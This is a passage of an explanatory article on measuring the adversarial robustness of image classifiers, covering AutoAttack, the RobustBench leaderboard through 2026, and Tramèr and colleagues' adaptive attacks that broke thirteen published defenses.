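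|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 (sum of all changes) | 10 of 13 | 0.6 |
| ℓ2 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 |
| ℓ∞ | 5 of 13 | −0.2 |

The biggest improvement was on an ImageNet model under an ℓ2 budget, where measured accuracy fell from 20.3% to 15.5%. Even the 4,000-pass version matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models under ℓ2. Under ℓ∞, the norm most common in defense papers, AutoAttack was still slightly stronger six years after its release, even against an ensemble allowed more passes.

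The new ensembles also give a model's accuracy at every budget, whereas AutoAttack needs a new run for each. The full curve is useful because models can rank differently at different budgets. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ2 budget, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking. The curve can also save time: if a new defense already scores below an older one at every budget after 4,000 passes, the evaluator can stop, because the remaining passes can only lower its score.

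Scionis and colleagues also criticize AutoAttack for not indicating how close its result is to the true robust accuracy. Their own measure of closeness only partly solves this problem, because it compares an ensemble with the best results from a fixed pool of attacks and so can't account for adversarial examples that the whole pool misses. The pool contains no gradient-free attack, and they acknowledge that their ensembles therefore can't reliably test defenses that mask gradients.

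## Re-tested defenses and the RobustBench leaderboard

In 2020, Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to re-test defenses from 35 papers, most from recent major conferences. They attacked the original networks where they could get them and otherwise retrained them with the released code. Several researchers did not reply or could not supply even the code, so the results omit the defenses that were hardest to check.

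For 48 of 49 deterministic models (those that always give the same answer to the same image), accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the defense's own paper had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The median drop was about 4 points.

The exception was a network by Qin and colleagues (2019), who had reported 52.81% robust accuracy. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 52.84%. They had run a version of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, which takes about 72,000 passes through the network for an image that survives, compared with 9,700 for AutoAttack.

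For most of the other overestimates, the choice of attack mattered more than the amount of computation. According to Croce and Hein, the original evaluations used about as much computation on average as AutoAttack. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, the component most like the attacks in the original papers, gave a lower figure than reported for only 21 of the 49 models, while Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss did so for 45.

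The table shows eight of the CIFAR-10 models, all tested with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Defense | Clean accuracy | Reported robust accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local linearization (Qin and colleagues) | 86.28% | 52.81% | 52.84% | +0.03 |
| Adversarial training with unlabeled images | 86.46% | 56.30% | 56.03% | −0.27 |
| Adversarial training after pre-training on other images | 87.11% | 57.4% | 54.92% | −2.48 |
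| Standard adversarial training | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% | −3.00 |
| Adversarial interpolation training | 90.25% | 68.7% | 36.45% | −32.25 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.82% | 66.9% | 26.93% | −39.97 |
| Restricting the network's hidden space | 89.16% | 32.32% | 0.28% | −32.04 |
| A replacement for the cross-entropy training loss | 93.52% | 31.4% | 0.00% | −31.40 |

### Overstated and broken defenses

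Few results fell between small overstatements and outright failures. Of the 46 deterministic models in the main part of the paper, 34 lost less than 7 points, nine lost more than 20, and three were in between.

Chance may explain part of some of the small drops, because some of the original papers tested only a sample of the images. With 1,000 images and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 points. But chance would have raised about as many figures as it lowered, and nearly all of them fell. Most of these papers probably used an attack that was slightly too weak, and their defenses still work about as described.

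Four networks had essentially no robustness. The largest drop was on MNIST, where the accuracy of a defense by Taghanaki and colleagues (2019) under attack fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. The other three were CIFAR-10 networks that AutoAttack reduced to less than 0.3%.

The defenses that kept some robustness had misled researchers more, because their papers had reported some of the highest scores. Four of the five highest reported CIFAR-10 scores at 8/255 came from defenses that re-testing showed to be less robust than standard adversarial training. Adversarial interpolation training fell from first to 17th among the 25 models at this budget. Standard adversarial training rose from 17th to 10th, although its score also fell.

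All four of those overrated models used some form of adversarial training, so the method doesn't guarantee robustness, although the most robust models also used variants of it. The clearest progress had come from more training data. The best CIFAR-10 network in the study, by Carmon and colleagues (2019), used additional unlabeled images and had a robust accuracy of 59.53% when re-tested, compared with a reported 62.5%.

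High accuracy on unaltered images, or clean accuracy, used to be a warning sign. Nine of the 25 CIFAR-10 models had clean accuracies above 89%, and eight of these fell more than 15 points below their reported robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The exception was the network by Carmon and colleagues. None of the other 16 models fell more than 12 points. Strong reported robustness was therefore suspect when it came without extra data or the usual loss of clean accuracy. High clean accuracy is no longer a warning sign, because the ten best CIFAR-10 models now all exceed 92%.

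The re-test nearly determined the true robust accuracy of one network, the most robust on MNIST. This network had been trained to allow mathematical guarantees, which prove that it classifies at least 93.32% of the test images correctly under any change of up to 0.3 per pixel value. It classified 93.96% correctly under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies between these two figures. Most of the other networks had no useful lower bound, and a stronger attack could still have reduced their scores a lot.

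### Randomized defenses

Croce and Hein also ran nine evaluations of randomized models, using the version of AutoAttack that averages over the random choices. Robust accuracy was lower than reported in all nine, and by more than 10 points in seven. The evaluations cover only three papers, so they are weaker evidence about randomized defenses in general than evaluations of nine separate papers would be.

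Six of them concern JEM, a model by Grathwohl and colleagues (2020) that they had tested in three settings with different amounts of random processing. At a budget of 8/255, the results were:

| Setting | Reported robust accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| JEM-0 | 19.8% | 6.36% |
| JEM-1 | 41.8% | 8.15% |
| JEM-10 | 47.6% | 9.92% |

Going from JEM-0 to JEM-10 adds almost 28 points of robustness in the original figures but less than 4 in the re-test. Croce and Hein computed adversarial examples only for JEM-0 and used the same images on JEM-1 and JEM-10, which worked because the random processing made little difference.

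Another randomized defense, by Yang and colleagues (2019), fell from 52.8% to 26.3% in the version that included adversarial training, below the 44% of standard adversarial training without randomness. An ensemble by Wang and colleagues (2019) held up best, falling from a reported 51.48% to 45.56%.

### Earlier attempts at a benchmark

A one-time study goes out of date as soon as researchers publish new defenses. Several groups had already tried to keep a more lasting record, and Croce and colleagues designed RobustBench with the problems of those earlier efforts in mind.

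DEEPSEC, by Ling and colleagues, tested many attacks against many defenses. Carlini objected that it averaged over the attacks instead of taking the worst case, tested defenses under threat models they were not trained for, and used excessively large changes to the inputs. Averaging makes a defense look too strong, and the other two mistakes tend to make it look too weak, so the published scores are hard to correct.

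The RobustML website collected the claims made for defenses, together with other people's attempts to refute them. It ran no attacks of its own, so a defense that nobody had attacked kept its original score, and outside evaluations came in too rarely to keep the site up to date. Two competitions, in 2017 and 2018, attracted attackers, but both had fixed deadlines and recorded only the best defenses of the time.

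Researchers usually tested new attacks on the same two adversarially trained models, one by Mądry and colleagues and one trained with TRADES. On the Mądry model, the best and second-best attacks on CIFAR-10 differed by only 0.03 points. A difference this small is weak evidence that one attack is better, and attacks can overfit to the two models. RobustBench therefore includes a "Model Zoo", a collection of robust networks that anyone can download and attack with a few lines of code.

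### How RobustBench tests a defense

RobustBench grew out of a leaderboard for AutoAttack. It now ranks models separately for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. To enter, developers must have a public paper and share the trained network with the maintainers, but they don't have to make the network public. The maintainers then run AutoAttack on it themselves. They may temporarily list a model they haven't received, using the developers' own AutoAttack result, but they mark it as unverified and can remove it later.

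They accept only models on which they expect a standard attack to work. This rules out three properties:

- **Zero gradients.** Gradient attacks fail, gradient-free attacks are usually weaker, and BPDA needs a substitute function that suits the particular defense.
- **Randomness.** EOT does not always suffice, and the noise also hinders black-box attacks. Since the answer can change from one run to the next, even the definition of robust accuracy is different.
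- **Optimization while classifying.** Computing gradients through a search like the one in Defense-GAN is very difficult or expensive, and a good attack usually needs a loss designed by hand.

These are much the same properties that caused the masked gradients in the 2018 study of ICLR defenses. Croce and colleagues say that randomness can improve robustness and that some mathematical guarantees depend on it, and they offer to lift the restrictions once a reliable standard test exists. Until then, they prefer trustworthy scores to a leaderboard open to every defense.

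Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the restrictions may introduce a bias. Developers of a randomized defense can't get an independent score from RobustBench, even though defenses of this kind most need independent tests. The ranking is also much more useful for comparing versions of adversarial training than for showing whether a very different approach could beat it.

Each leaderboard entry lists the model's accuracy under AutoAttack and its "best known" robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure from AutoAttack or any other valid attack. Anyone can submit a result from a stronger attack. The best known score determines the ranking in most cases and is meant to discourage developers from designing defenses specifically to stop AutoAttack.

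AutoAttack also flags results that may be unreliable. If Square Attack, which runs last, lowers accuracy by more than another 0.2 percentage points (20 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images), the program prints a warning and the leaderboard marks the entry. Croce and colleagues added this flag because AutoAttack had overestimated the robustness of k-Winners-Take-All, a network design by Xiao and colleagues.

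### The leaderboard in 2026

In April 2026, RobustBench listed 98 defended models for CIFAR-10 at the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The largest network by Bartoldson and colleagues had the highest robust accuracy, 73.71%, with a clean accuracy of 93.68%. The leaderboard lists no attack that lowers this robust accuracy further. The next table shows how the highest robust accuracy rose over time, using each model's "best known" value.

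| Year of the paper or venue | What the best model used | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Standard adversarial training | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Additional unlabeled images | 59.53% |
| 2020 | A larger network and additional images | 65.87% |
| 2021 | Better data augmentation | 66.56% |
| 2023 | A new network design and 50 million generated images | 71.07% |
| 2024 | A still larger network and 300 million generated images | 73.71% |

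All of these models use adversarial training. The amount of training data has changed much more than the attack used in training, and now far exceeds the data set's own 50,000 training images. The first year brought more improvement (15.5 points) than the next five combined (14.2 points).

On the CIFAR-100 leaderboard, the best model has a robust accuracy of 42.66% at the same ℓ∞ budget. In an August 2025 copy of the project's documentation, Croce and colleagues list best scores of 59.68% for ImageNet at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and 84.97% for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

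Of the 98 CIFAR-10 models, 16 have a "best known" score below their AutoAttack score. For 12 of them, the lower score comes from the developers' own evaluation and is at most 0.37 points lower. On CIFAR-100, an outside attack called MALT lowered the scores of two leading models by only 0.01 and 0.06 points. AutoAttack thus seems quite accurate for ordinary adversarially trained networks, at least compared with other known attacks. For the other 82 CIFAR-10 models, the two scores are equal. This could mean that other attacks failed or that nobody tried any, since the leaderboard doesn't record unsuccessful attempts.

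The four largest corrections, all of more than 2 points, are for less conventional models. One is the k-Winners-Take-All network. The other three, and a similar entry on the CIFAR-100 leaderboard, each add a new component to an existing adversarially trained network. In three of these four models, the component is MeanSparse, by Amini and colleagues. In the fourth, it is a Neural ODE block, which computes its output by solving a differential equation.

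| Addition | Original network, best known | With the addition, under AutoAttack | With the addition, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on the Bartoldson network (CIFAR-10) | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on the best network of 2023 (CIFAR-10) | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse on the best CIFAR-100 network | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block on the best network of 2021 (CIFAR-10) | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

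In all four cases, the addition seemed to improve robustness under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack showed that it had slightly reduced robustness. MeanSparse's record of 75.28% was therefore an overestimate. Bunzel still calls this model the most robust on CIFAR-10 because *VanillaBench* uses the AutoAttack column.

The stronger attack on MeanSparse combined Auto-PGD with BPDA. MeanSparse replaces an internal signal with its average value whenever the two are close. This makes the gradient zero, as in the rounding example, but only for the signals that are replaced. The attack on the Neural ODE model used adversarial examples computed on the original network without the new block, as the 2019 guide recommends.

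The warning flag caught the Neural ODE model and the k-Winners-Take-All network but none of the MeanSparse models. It can miss a defense that weakens both Square Attack and the gradient attacks. The leaderboard lists the flag as "unknown" for 31 of the CIFAR-10 models, mostly older ones.

### Whether the leaderboard is still current

RobustBench is still online, but its maintainers don't seem to be adding new models. In April 2026, none of its CIFAR-10 entries was dated later than 2024, and Bunzel counted the same number of models for a paper published in July 2026. Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source software, dated the last change to the project's code to March 31, 2025. The maintainers had not formally ended the project by archiving it when the service checked in August 2025.

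At least one stronger result is missing from the leaderboard. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) reported 74.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, 1.26 points more than the top entry. All the best CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard include a WideResNet, a type of network that processes small neighboring patches of an image. Wu and colleagues used a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the image directly. Transformers tend to overfit on small data sets, so the researchers added 50 million generated images and trained the largest model for 10,000 epochs.

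Wu and colleagues also reported 44.07% on CIFAR-100 and 86.06% on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ2 budget, again more than the best entries on RobustBench. These are the developers' own results, which RobustBench was created to avoid relying on. Some caution is also warranted because they trained the CIFAR-10 model with TRADES at β = 3, which sometimes masked gradients in the experiments by Li and colleagues. But they used batches of 1,024 images, well above the sizes that caused problems in those experiments. The result is therefore plausible, though an independent test would be worthwhile.

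A researcher can no longer rely on RobustBench alone to find the current record, because newer models are missing from it. Its collection of models is still useful for comparing attacks, and the missing models don't make its older scores less accurate.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy but seldom compare it with an ordinary model's. Bunzel made this comparison for four of the RobustBench leaderboards. The table gives the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points.

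| Leaderboard | Models | Compared with the best ordinary model | Compared with a similar architecture | Ten most robust models compared with the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 21.2 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 13.1 |

The top network by Bartoldson and colleagues misclassifies 6.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, while the best ordinary model misclassifies 0.5%. Someone who chooses the robust network for practical use would therefore get about 12 times as many errors when nobody is attacking.

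This comparison overstates the effect of adversarial training, because the best ordinary models also have better architectures. Comparing similar architectures is fairer in this respect, but the figures are rough, because for 94 of the 184 models with a match, Bunzel had to use the accuracy of a related architecture instead of the same one. The leading robust models are also trained on millions of generated images, while the ordinary networks they are matched with generally aren't, which probably makes the loss of accuracy look smaller than it is.

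Greater robustness does not always mean lower clean accuracy. On all four leaderboards, the ten most robust models lose less clean accuracy than the average robust model. Standard adversarial training reached 87.14% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the current top model reaches 93.68% and is also far more robust. Larger networks and more data have improved both accuracy and robustness.

Some developers reduce the loss of clean accuracy by combining a robust network with an ordinary one. A model of this kind has the smallest loss on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard, 4.27 points, with 95.23% clean and 68.06% robust accuracy. A network with a mathematical guarantee of robustness has the largest loss, almost 55 points. It classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, but its robust accuracy is known almost exactly, between the proven minimum of 32.24% and the 32.64% measured under AutoAttack.

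Robust models can be worse than ordinary ones in ways that clean accuracy doesn't measure. Croce and colleagues found that most models trained for ℓ∞ robustness are underconfident, meaning they are right more often than their probabilities suggest. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 21%, compared with 4% for an ordinary network. Rescaling the scores after training removes much of this difference, but not all. Many robust models are also worse at recognizing when an image doesn't belong to any of their classes.

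Resistance to an attacker's small changes doesn't necessarily carry over to fog. In an example from the RobustBench documentation, Croce and colleagues tested four models on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% of them correctly, while the three adversarially trained networks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Fog is an unfavorable case for adversarial training, which helps on average across the 15 or so kinds of noise, blur and other damage in the standard test.

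## Attacks built for one particular defense

RobustBench excludes defenses that make random choices, have zero gradients or run an optimization while classifying, because no standard attack tests them reliably. Testing such a defense requires an attack built for it. Tramèr and colleagues built attacks for thirteen defenses in 2020 and described the whole process for each, including failed attempts. Earlier re-evaluations had mostly presented only the attack that worked. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that this encouraged researchers to test their own defenses by reusing an adaptive attack that had beaten an older one, without asking what should change.

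The thirteen attacks combined only existing techniques, such as PGD, BPDA and EOT, and each was simpler than the adaptive attacks in the paper that proposed the defense. A simple attack is easier to fix when it fails because there are only a few possible reasons for the failure.

### From reading the paper to a working attack

The work starts with reading the paper for reasons why its attacks might have failed on a weak defense. Odd numbers are a good clue. One of the thirteen defenses was the ensemble of networks trained to make different mistakes, which Pintor and colleagues later re-tested as well. Its inventors reported 30.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.02. A leading adversarially trained network had only 27.8%, and it's unlikely that an ensemble without adversarial training would do better. In their paper, PGD did worse than an almost identical attack that lacks the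 random starting point, although random starts usually help. Tramèr and colleagues guessed that the attacks had simply stopped too early, after ten steps. They then changed one thing at a time, at a budget of 0.01:

| Attack on the ensemble | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 48% |
| Step size three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three random starts | 7% |
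| A different attack on the surviving images | 5% |
| The different attack, repeated | 0% |

The alternative attack starts from a badly distorted image that the model already misclassifies and follows the decision boundary back toward the original image. None of these steps depends on how the ensemble works, so the original evaluation required persistence more than inventiveness.

Reading a defense's code often helps more than reading its theory. A defense based on error-correcting codes gives each class a string of zeros and ones, trains separate networks to predict the digits, and picks the class with the closest string. Its inventors reported nearly 40% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, which is large enough to turn every image gray. They cited the same accuracy curve as evidence against gradient masking, because accuracy fell quickly at small budgets. In the code, the networks' outputs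 went through a sigmoid, a logarithm, a softmax and a second logarithm before reaching the attacker's loss, which is numerically very unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoids and the first logarithm and switched to a margin loss. At a budget of 0.031, accuracy fell from the reported 57% to below 20%. It fell below 5% when they also targeted each wrong class in turn, started five times from random points and kept any adversarial example found along the way.

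In another case the bug was in PGD itself. The code for the detector "Turning a Weakness into a Strength" used the raw gradient instead of its sign. With the cross-entropy loss and a confident model, that gradient can be 10⁻⁵ or smaller, so the attack hardly changes the image. PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with the cross-entropy loss and 32% with a margin loss, which suggested a bug because the two usually differ by a few points at most. The inventors replied that they had left the sign out on purpose.

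An evaluator can save a lot of effort on a complicated defense by finding the part that decides the outcome. One "generative classifier" runs three networks for every class, draws ten random samples and adds up four terms to get the class's score. Only one of these terms varied much across classes. Attacking that term alone with PGD, using 100 samples instead of ten to steady the gradient, cut accuracy below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

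In an earlier attempt, trying random noise a few thousand times per image brought the MNIST model's accuracy below 50%. The noise wasn't responsible, because the model also misclassified the same unaltered digit 5% to 10% of the time across repeated runs. An attacker could therefore just keep submitting the original image.

### A loss that rises only with success

Most attacks work by raising a loss, and it's easy to choose a loss that can rise without bringing the attacker closer to success. Tramèr and colleagues call such a loss inconsistent. An inconsistent loss is a worse problem than one that is hard to optimize, because the attack could fail even with a perfect optimizer.

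A defense called asymmetrical adversarial training shows the problem clearly. It has one detector for each class, which gives the image a score hᵢ(x). The model answers with the highest-scoring class and rejects the image if even that score is too low. The inventors' own adaptive attack raised the score of the best wrong class:

$$L(x', y) = \max_{i \neq y} h_i(x')$$

Suppose the picture shows a cat, and the detectors for cat, dog and horse give it scores of 4, 3 and −1. An attack that adds 2 to every score raises this loss from 3 to 5. The model still answers "cat", and is now less likely to reject the picture. The replacement picks a target class t and works in two stages:

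$$L(x', t) = \begin{cases} h_t(x') - \max_{i \neq t} h_i(x') & \text{while this is below } \kappa \\ h_t(x') & \text{afterwards} \end{cases}$$

Here κ is a small positive constant. In the example, the first line gives −1 for "dog" and stays at −1 if every score rises equally, so the attack gains nothing by raising them all together. Once "dog" leads by κ, the attack raises that score further to avoid rejection. Running the attack for each wrong class and keeping the best result lowered the model's robust accuracy from 55% to 37%.

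Adding terms to a loss makes this problem more likely. "Turning a Weakness into a Strength" attacked its own detector with a loss that summed four terms, and did almost nothing to balance them. The detector rejects an image if random noise changes the model's output too much, or if an attack needs too many steps to change the model's answer. An adversarial example therefore has to be neither too close to the decision boundary nor too far from it.

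Tramèr and colleagues gave up on a combined loss and looked for such a point directly. They used PGD to make a very confident adversarial example x′ and then searched the straight line between it and the original:

$$x_\alpha = \alpha x' + (1-\alpha)x$$

Trying 1,000 values of α took several minutes per image and sometimes failed, because the right value could be below 10⁻⁴. A binary search fixed both problems. If the detector rejected the image for being too far from the boundary, the search moved it closer, and if noise changed the classifier's output too much, the search moved it farther away. This attack reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and less than 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the adversarial examples.

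They broke their own consistency guideline, though, when a cruder loss was enough. EMPIR takes a majority vote among three networks that compute with different numerical precision. An attack only has to fool two of them, but theirs raised the loss of the three networks' averaged probabilities, which wastes effort on the third. This loss still reduced accuracy to 1.5% after 100 steps, so they had little reason to design a better one.

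### What happened to the thirteen claims

Tramèr and colleagues chose defenses that each illustrated a distinct idea and had been accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences. If two defenses seemed likely to fail in the same way, they took only one. The sample isn't random, but they reported the results for every defense they selected. Unless the table gives another setting, the percentages are accuracies on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of about 8/255.

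| Defense | Original result | Result in 2020 | Main weakness of the original test |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | 50.0% | 0.16% | No strong attack that works without gradients |
| The Odds are Odd (detector) | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% detected | Loss that made the examples conspicuous |
| Generative classifiers | Above 0% even at 25/255 | 0% | Attack on every part at once |
| Sparse Fourier transform (MNIST) | Over 75% with 55 pixels changed | Typically broken by changing 15 pixels | Attack ignored the defense |
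| New training loss | 31.4% | Under 0.5% | Attack loss that didn't suit the model |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | Under 5% | Unstable gradients |
| Ensemble diversity (budget 0.01) | 48.4% | 0% | Too few steps |
| EMPIR | 13.5% at budget 0.1 | 1.5% at budget 0.031 | No adaptive attack |
| Temporal dependency (speech detector) | Some attacks failed with no limit on the change | All succeeded | Probably a faulty attack |
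| Mixup inference | About 57% | 43.9% | Averaged finished attacks instead of gradients |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 50% | 32% | No averaging over random choices |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 55% | 37% | Inconsistent loss |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (detector) | Attacks succeeded 8.5% to 32% of the time in one setting | 0%, none detected | Four competing terms in the loss |

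Some of the original claims were implausible before anyone ran an attack. The Fourier defense compresses an image of a digit and reconstructs it. Its inventors claimed over 75% accuracy after an attacker had changed 55 pixels, although earlier work had shown that changing 25 pixels is enough to make people read a different digit. The defense had no step that blocks gradients, so a standard attack on the compression and the classifier together succeeded with a median of 14.8 changed pixels, close to the roughly 15 needed against an undefended network.

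Only three of the image classifiers kept more than 5% accuracy, and all three used some form of adversarial training.

Tramèr and colleagues contacted the inventors of all thirteen defenses before publishing and offered them code or adversarial examples to check. Twelve teams confirmed that the new evaluations were accurate, and the thirteenth didn't answer. These confirmations are unusually good support for the refutations, since the inventors had the most reason to find a mistake.

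### k-Winners-Take-All

Most defenses that mask gradients do so by accident, but Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) did it on purpose in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*. They accepted that they couldn't get rid of adversarial examples and tried to make them hard to find.

The k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA) defense changes only the network's activation function, replacing ReLU with k-WTA. A ReLU passes on every positive signal, while k-WTA passes on only the k largest signals in a layer and sets the rest to zero. The designer sets k as a fixed share γ of the layer's size, such as 0.1. A tiny change to the image can push one signal out of the top k and let another in, and the next layer may treat the two very differently.

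Suppose a layer has four units and k is 2, and a unit in the next layer adds up their signals with weights 1, 2, −2 and 1. Exchanging the second and third places makes almost no difference with ReLU and a very large one with k-WTA:

| Signals | Sum with ReLU | Sum with k-WTA |
|---|---|---|
| 5.00, 3.01, 3.00, 1.00 | 6.02 | 11.02 |
| 5.00, 2.99, 3.01, 1.00 | 5.96 | −1.02 |

The inventors proved that such jumps are everywhere in a wide enough layer. Take a layer with m inputs, l units and random weights, and let β be the squared distance between two inputs relative to the size of the first (ignoring any change that only rescales the input). If

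$$l \ge \Omega\Big(\frac{m}{\gamma\beta}\,\log\frac{m}{\gamma\beta}\Big)$$

then the two inputs have different sets of winners with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵐ. The wider the layer, the smaller the change that crosses a jump. Training still works, because the jumps are much rarer when the weights change than when the image does, and the training loss adds up many images, so that a jump on one of them hardly matters.

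Xiao and colleagues knew that BPDA had beaten other discontinuous defenses, but they knew of no smooth function that resembles k-WTA. Even if one existed, they argued, an attacker would have to use it in every layer, and the errors would accumulate. They also looked for a known sign of masking, black-box attacks that do better than white-box ones, and didn't find it. On an adversarially trained ResNet-18, a common image network, accuracy was 50.7% under white-box attacks and 67.2% on adversarial examples from a separately trained copy. With ReLUs instead of k-WTA, white-box accuracy was 43.6%, so k-WTA seemed to add 7 points.

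The black-box comparison is the weak spot. Tramèr and colleagues note that two networks with the same design can differ a lot internally if trained from different random starting weights, so adversarial examples often don't transfer between them. In their experience, even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can't refute a claim of 50% robustness or less. The inventors had not tried attacks that query the defended model itself, and they had used only 20 to 40 steps for several attacks.

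Running PGD for 400 steps didn't solve the problem. The loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. Plotting the loss near an ordinary image showed why. The loss stayed almost flat, jumped to a new level after a tiny change to the image, and then stayed flat again. The gradient describes only the current plateau, which is much smaller than one step of the attack.

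The tailored attack therefore estimated how the loss changes on average over an area much wider than the plateau. At each of 100 steps, it sampled 20,000 random changes to the current image, in opposite pairs, with a standard deviation equal to the whole budget of 8/255. This took about two million loss evaluations per image, roughly 200 times as many passes as AutoAttack makes. Accuracy fell to 0.16%, and to 0% for a network trained without adversarial examples, for which the inventors had reported 13.1%.

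The 0.16% was measured on a different network, so it does not continue the series of falling estimates that Croce and colleagues recorded for k-WTA on RobustBench. All the networks in this table had adversarial training and γ = 0.1, and the budgets are practically equal (0.031 for the first and 8/255, or 0.0314, for the tailored attack).

| Network | Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | The inventors' attacks | 52.4% |
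| DenseNet-121 | AutoAttack | 18.50% |
| DenseNet-121 | Square Attack with 30 random starts | 7.40% |
| ResNet-18 | The inventors' attacks | 50.7% |
| ResNet-18 | Tailored attack | 0.16% |

Even the first three rows may not match exactly. The DenseNet tested with AutoAttack classified 79.28% of unaltered images correctly, while the paper reports 81.6% for its version. But these networks differ far too little to explain a drop from about 50% to almost zero, and the DenseNet would probably do no better against the tailored attack.

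Like thermometer encoding, k-WTA made adversarial training less effective, probably because the eight-step PGD attack used in training couldn't find good adversarial examples. The same ResNet-18 design keeps over 40% robust accuracy when adversarially trained without k-WTA.

### The Odds are Odd

Roth and colleagues (2019) built a detector on the idea that adversarial examples are fragile. If a little random noise changes the model's scores a lot, the detector rejects the image. For the predicted class y and each other class i, it measures how much of the lead in score disappears on average when noise ν is added:

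$$\bar\Delta_{y,i}(x) = \big(z_y(x) - z_i(x)\big) - \mathbb{E}_{\nu}\big[z_y(x+\nu) - z_i(x+\nu)\big]$$

Adding noise to an ordinary image only slightly reduces the predicted class's lead. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that standard attacks produce a large drop in one of two ways. PGD keeps raising the loss long after the model has changed its prediction, which gives the wrong class a huge lead that noise can greatly reduce. An attack that looks for the smallest successful change stops at the decision boundary, where noise easily restores the correct class. The made-up numbers below illustrate both cases for a detector that rejects any drop above 3.

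| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Lead lost | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 6 | 5 | 1 | accepts |
| PGD | 30 | 10 | 20 | rejects |
| PGD with EOT | 40 | 30 | 10 | rejects |
| Smallest successful change | 0.1 | −5 | 5.1 | rejects |
| Scores copied from an ordinary image | 6 | 5 | 1 | accepts |

Roth and colleagues tried to account for the noise by adding EOT to PGD, but the attack still rarely succeeded. EOT makes the wrong answer more robust to noise, but the cross-entropy loss still rewards an abnormally large lead for that answer. The loss is inconsistent because increasing it helps fool the classifier but, past a certain point, makes the attack easier to detect.

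A better goal is to look normal. The new attack picks an ordinary image xₜ from another class and changes x until the model gives it the same scores:

$$\min_{x'} \; \|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

This attack always fooled the classifier. The detector, which had caught 71.4% of attacks in the original tests, caught 17% with one kind of noise and 10% with ten kinds. Averaging the new loss over the noise, as in EOT, reduced detection to 0%, below the rate at which the detector mistakenly rejects ordinary images. Hosseini and colleagues had independently found a very similar attack in 2019.

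Copying internal signals from an ordinary image is generally useful against detectors, because any statistic computed from those signals then looks ordinary. It also beat the CIFAR-10 version of the generative classifier, including its detector, every time. But it may fail against an adversarially trained network, whose scores are hard to push toward those of another class. Tramèr and colleagues did not determine how well the noise test would work on such a network.

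The speech detector in the table transcribes the first part of a recording alone and checks that the result matches the start of the full transcript. Its inventors had the right idea when they tried attacking both transcripts at once, but their attack sometimes failed even with no limit on the change to the recording. A working attack always succeeds without a limit. The 2020 attack pushed both the full and partial transcripts toward the attacker's chosen sentence, using cuts at 25%, 50% and 75% of the recording's length because the strongest version of the detector picks the cut at random. Every attack succeeded, with a median change of 46 on a scale of 65,536 values, compared with 41 without the detector.

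### Where some robustness survived

A model can keep a respectable accuracy under a tailored attack even if its defense contributes nothing. Mixup inference blends the input with other images, 60% to 40%, and averages the model's scores over 15 such blends. The paper that introduced it applied it to an adversarially trained network with 42.5% robust accuracy and reported about 57% against an adaptive attack. That attack computed several adversarial images separately and averaged them. The paper's appendix described a stronger attack, which averages the gradient over many blends, but the code implemented the weaker one.

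When Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD through the whole blending step, accuracy fell to 43.9%. They stopped after 50 steps because the defense is slow to run, and thought that more steps would lower accuracy further. Almost all of the remaining accuracy therefore comes from the original network.

ME-Net deletes a large share of an image's pixels at random, reconstructs the image from the rest and classifies the reconstruction. The original evaluation was thorough. It included black-box, white-box and adaptive attacks, and used BPDA to approximate gradients through the reconstruction. But it didn't average gradients over the random deletions at each attack step. Averaging 40 gradients lowered accuracy from 35% to 15% without adversarial training, and from 50% to 32% with it, which is below what adversarial training achieves alone.

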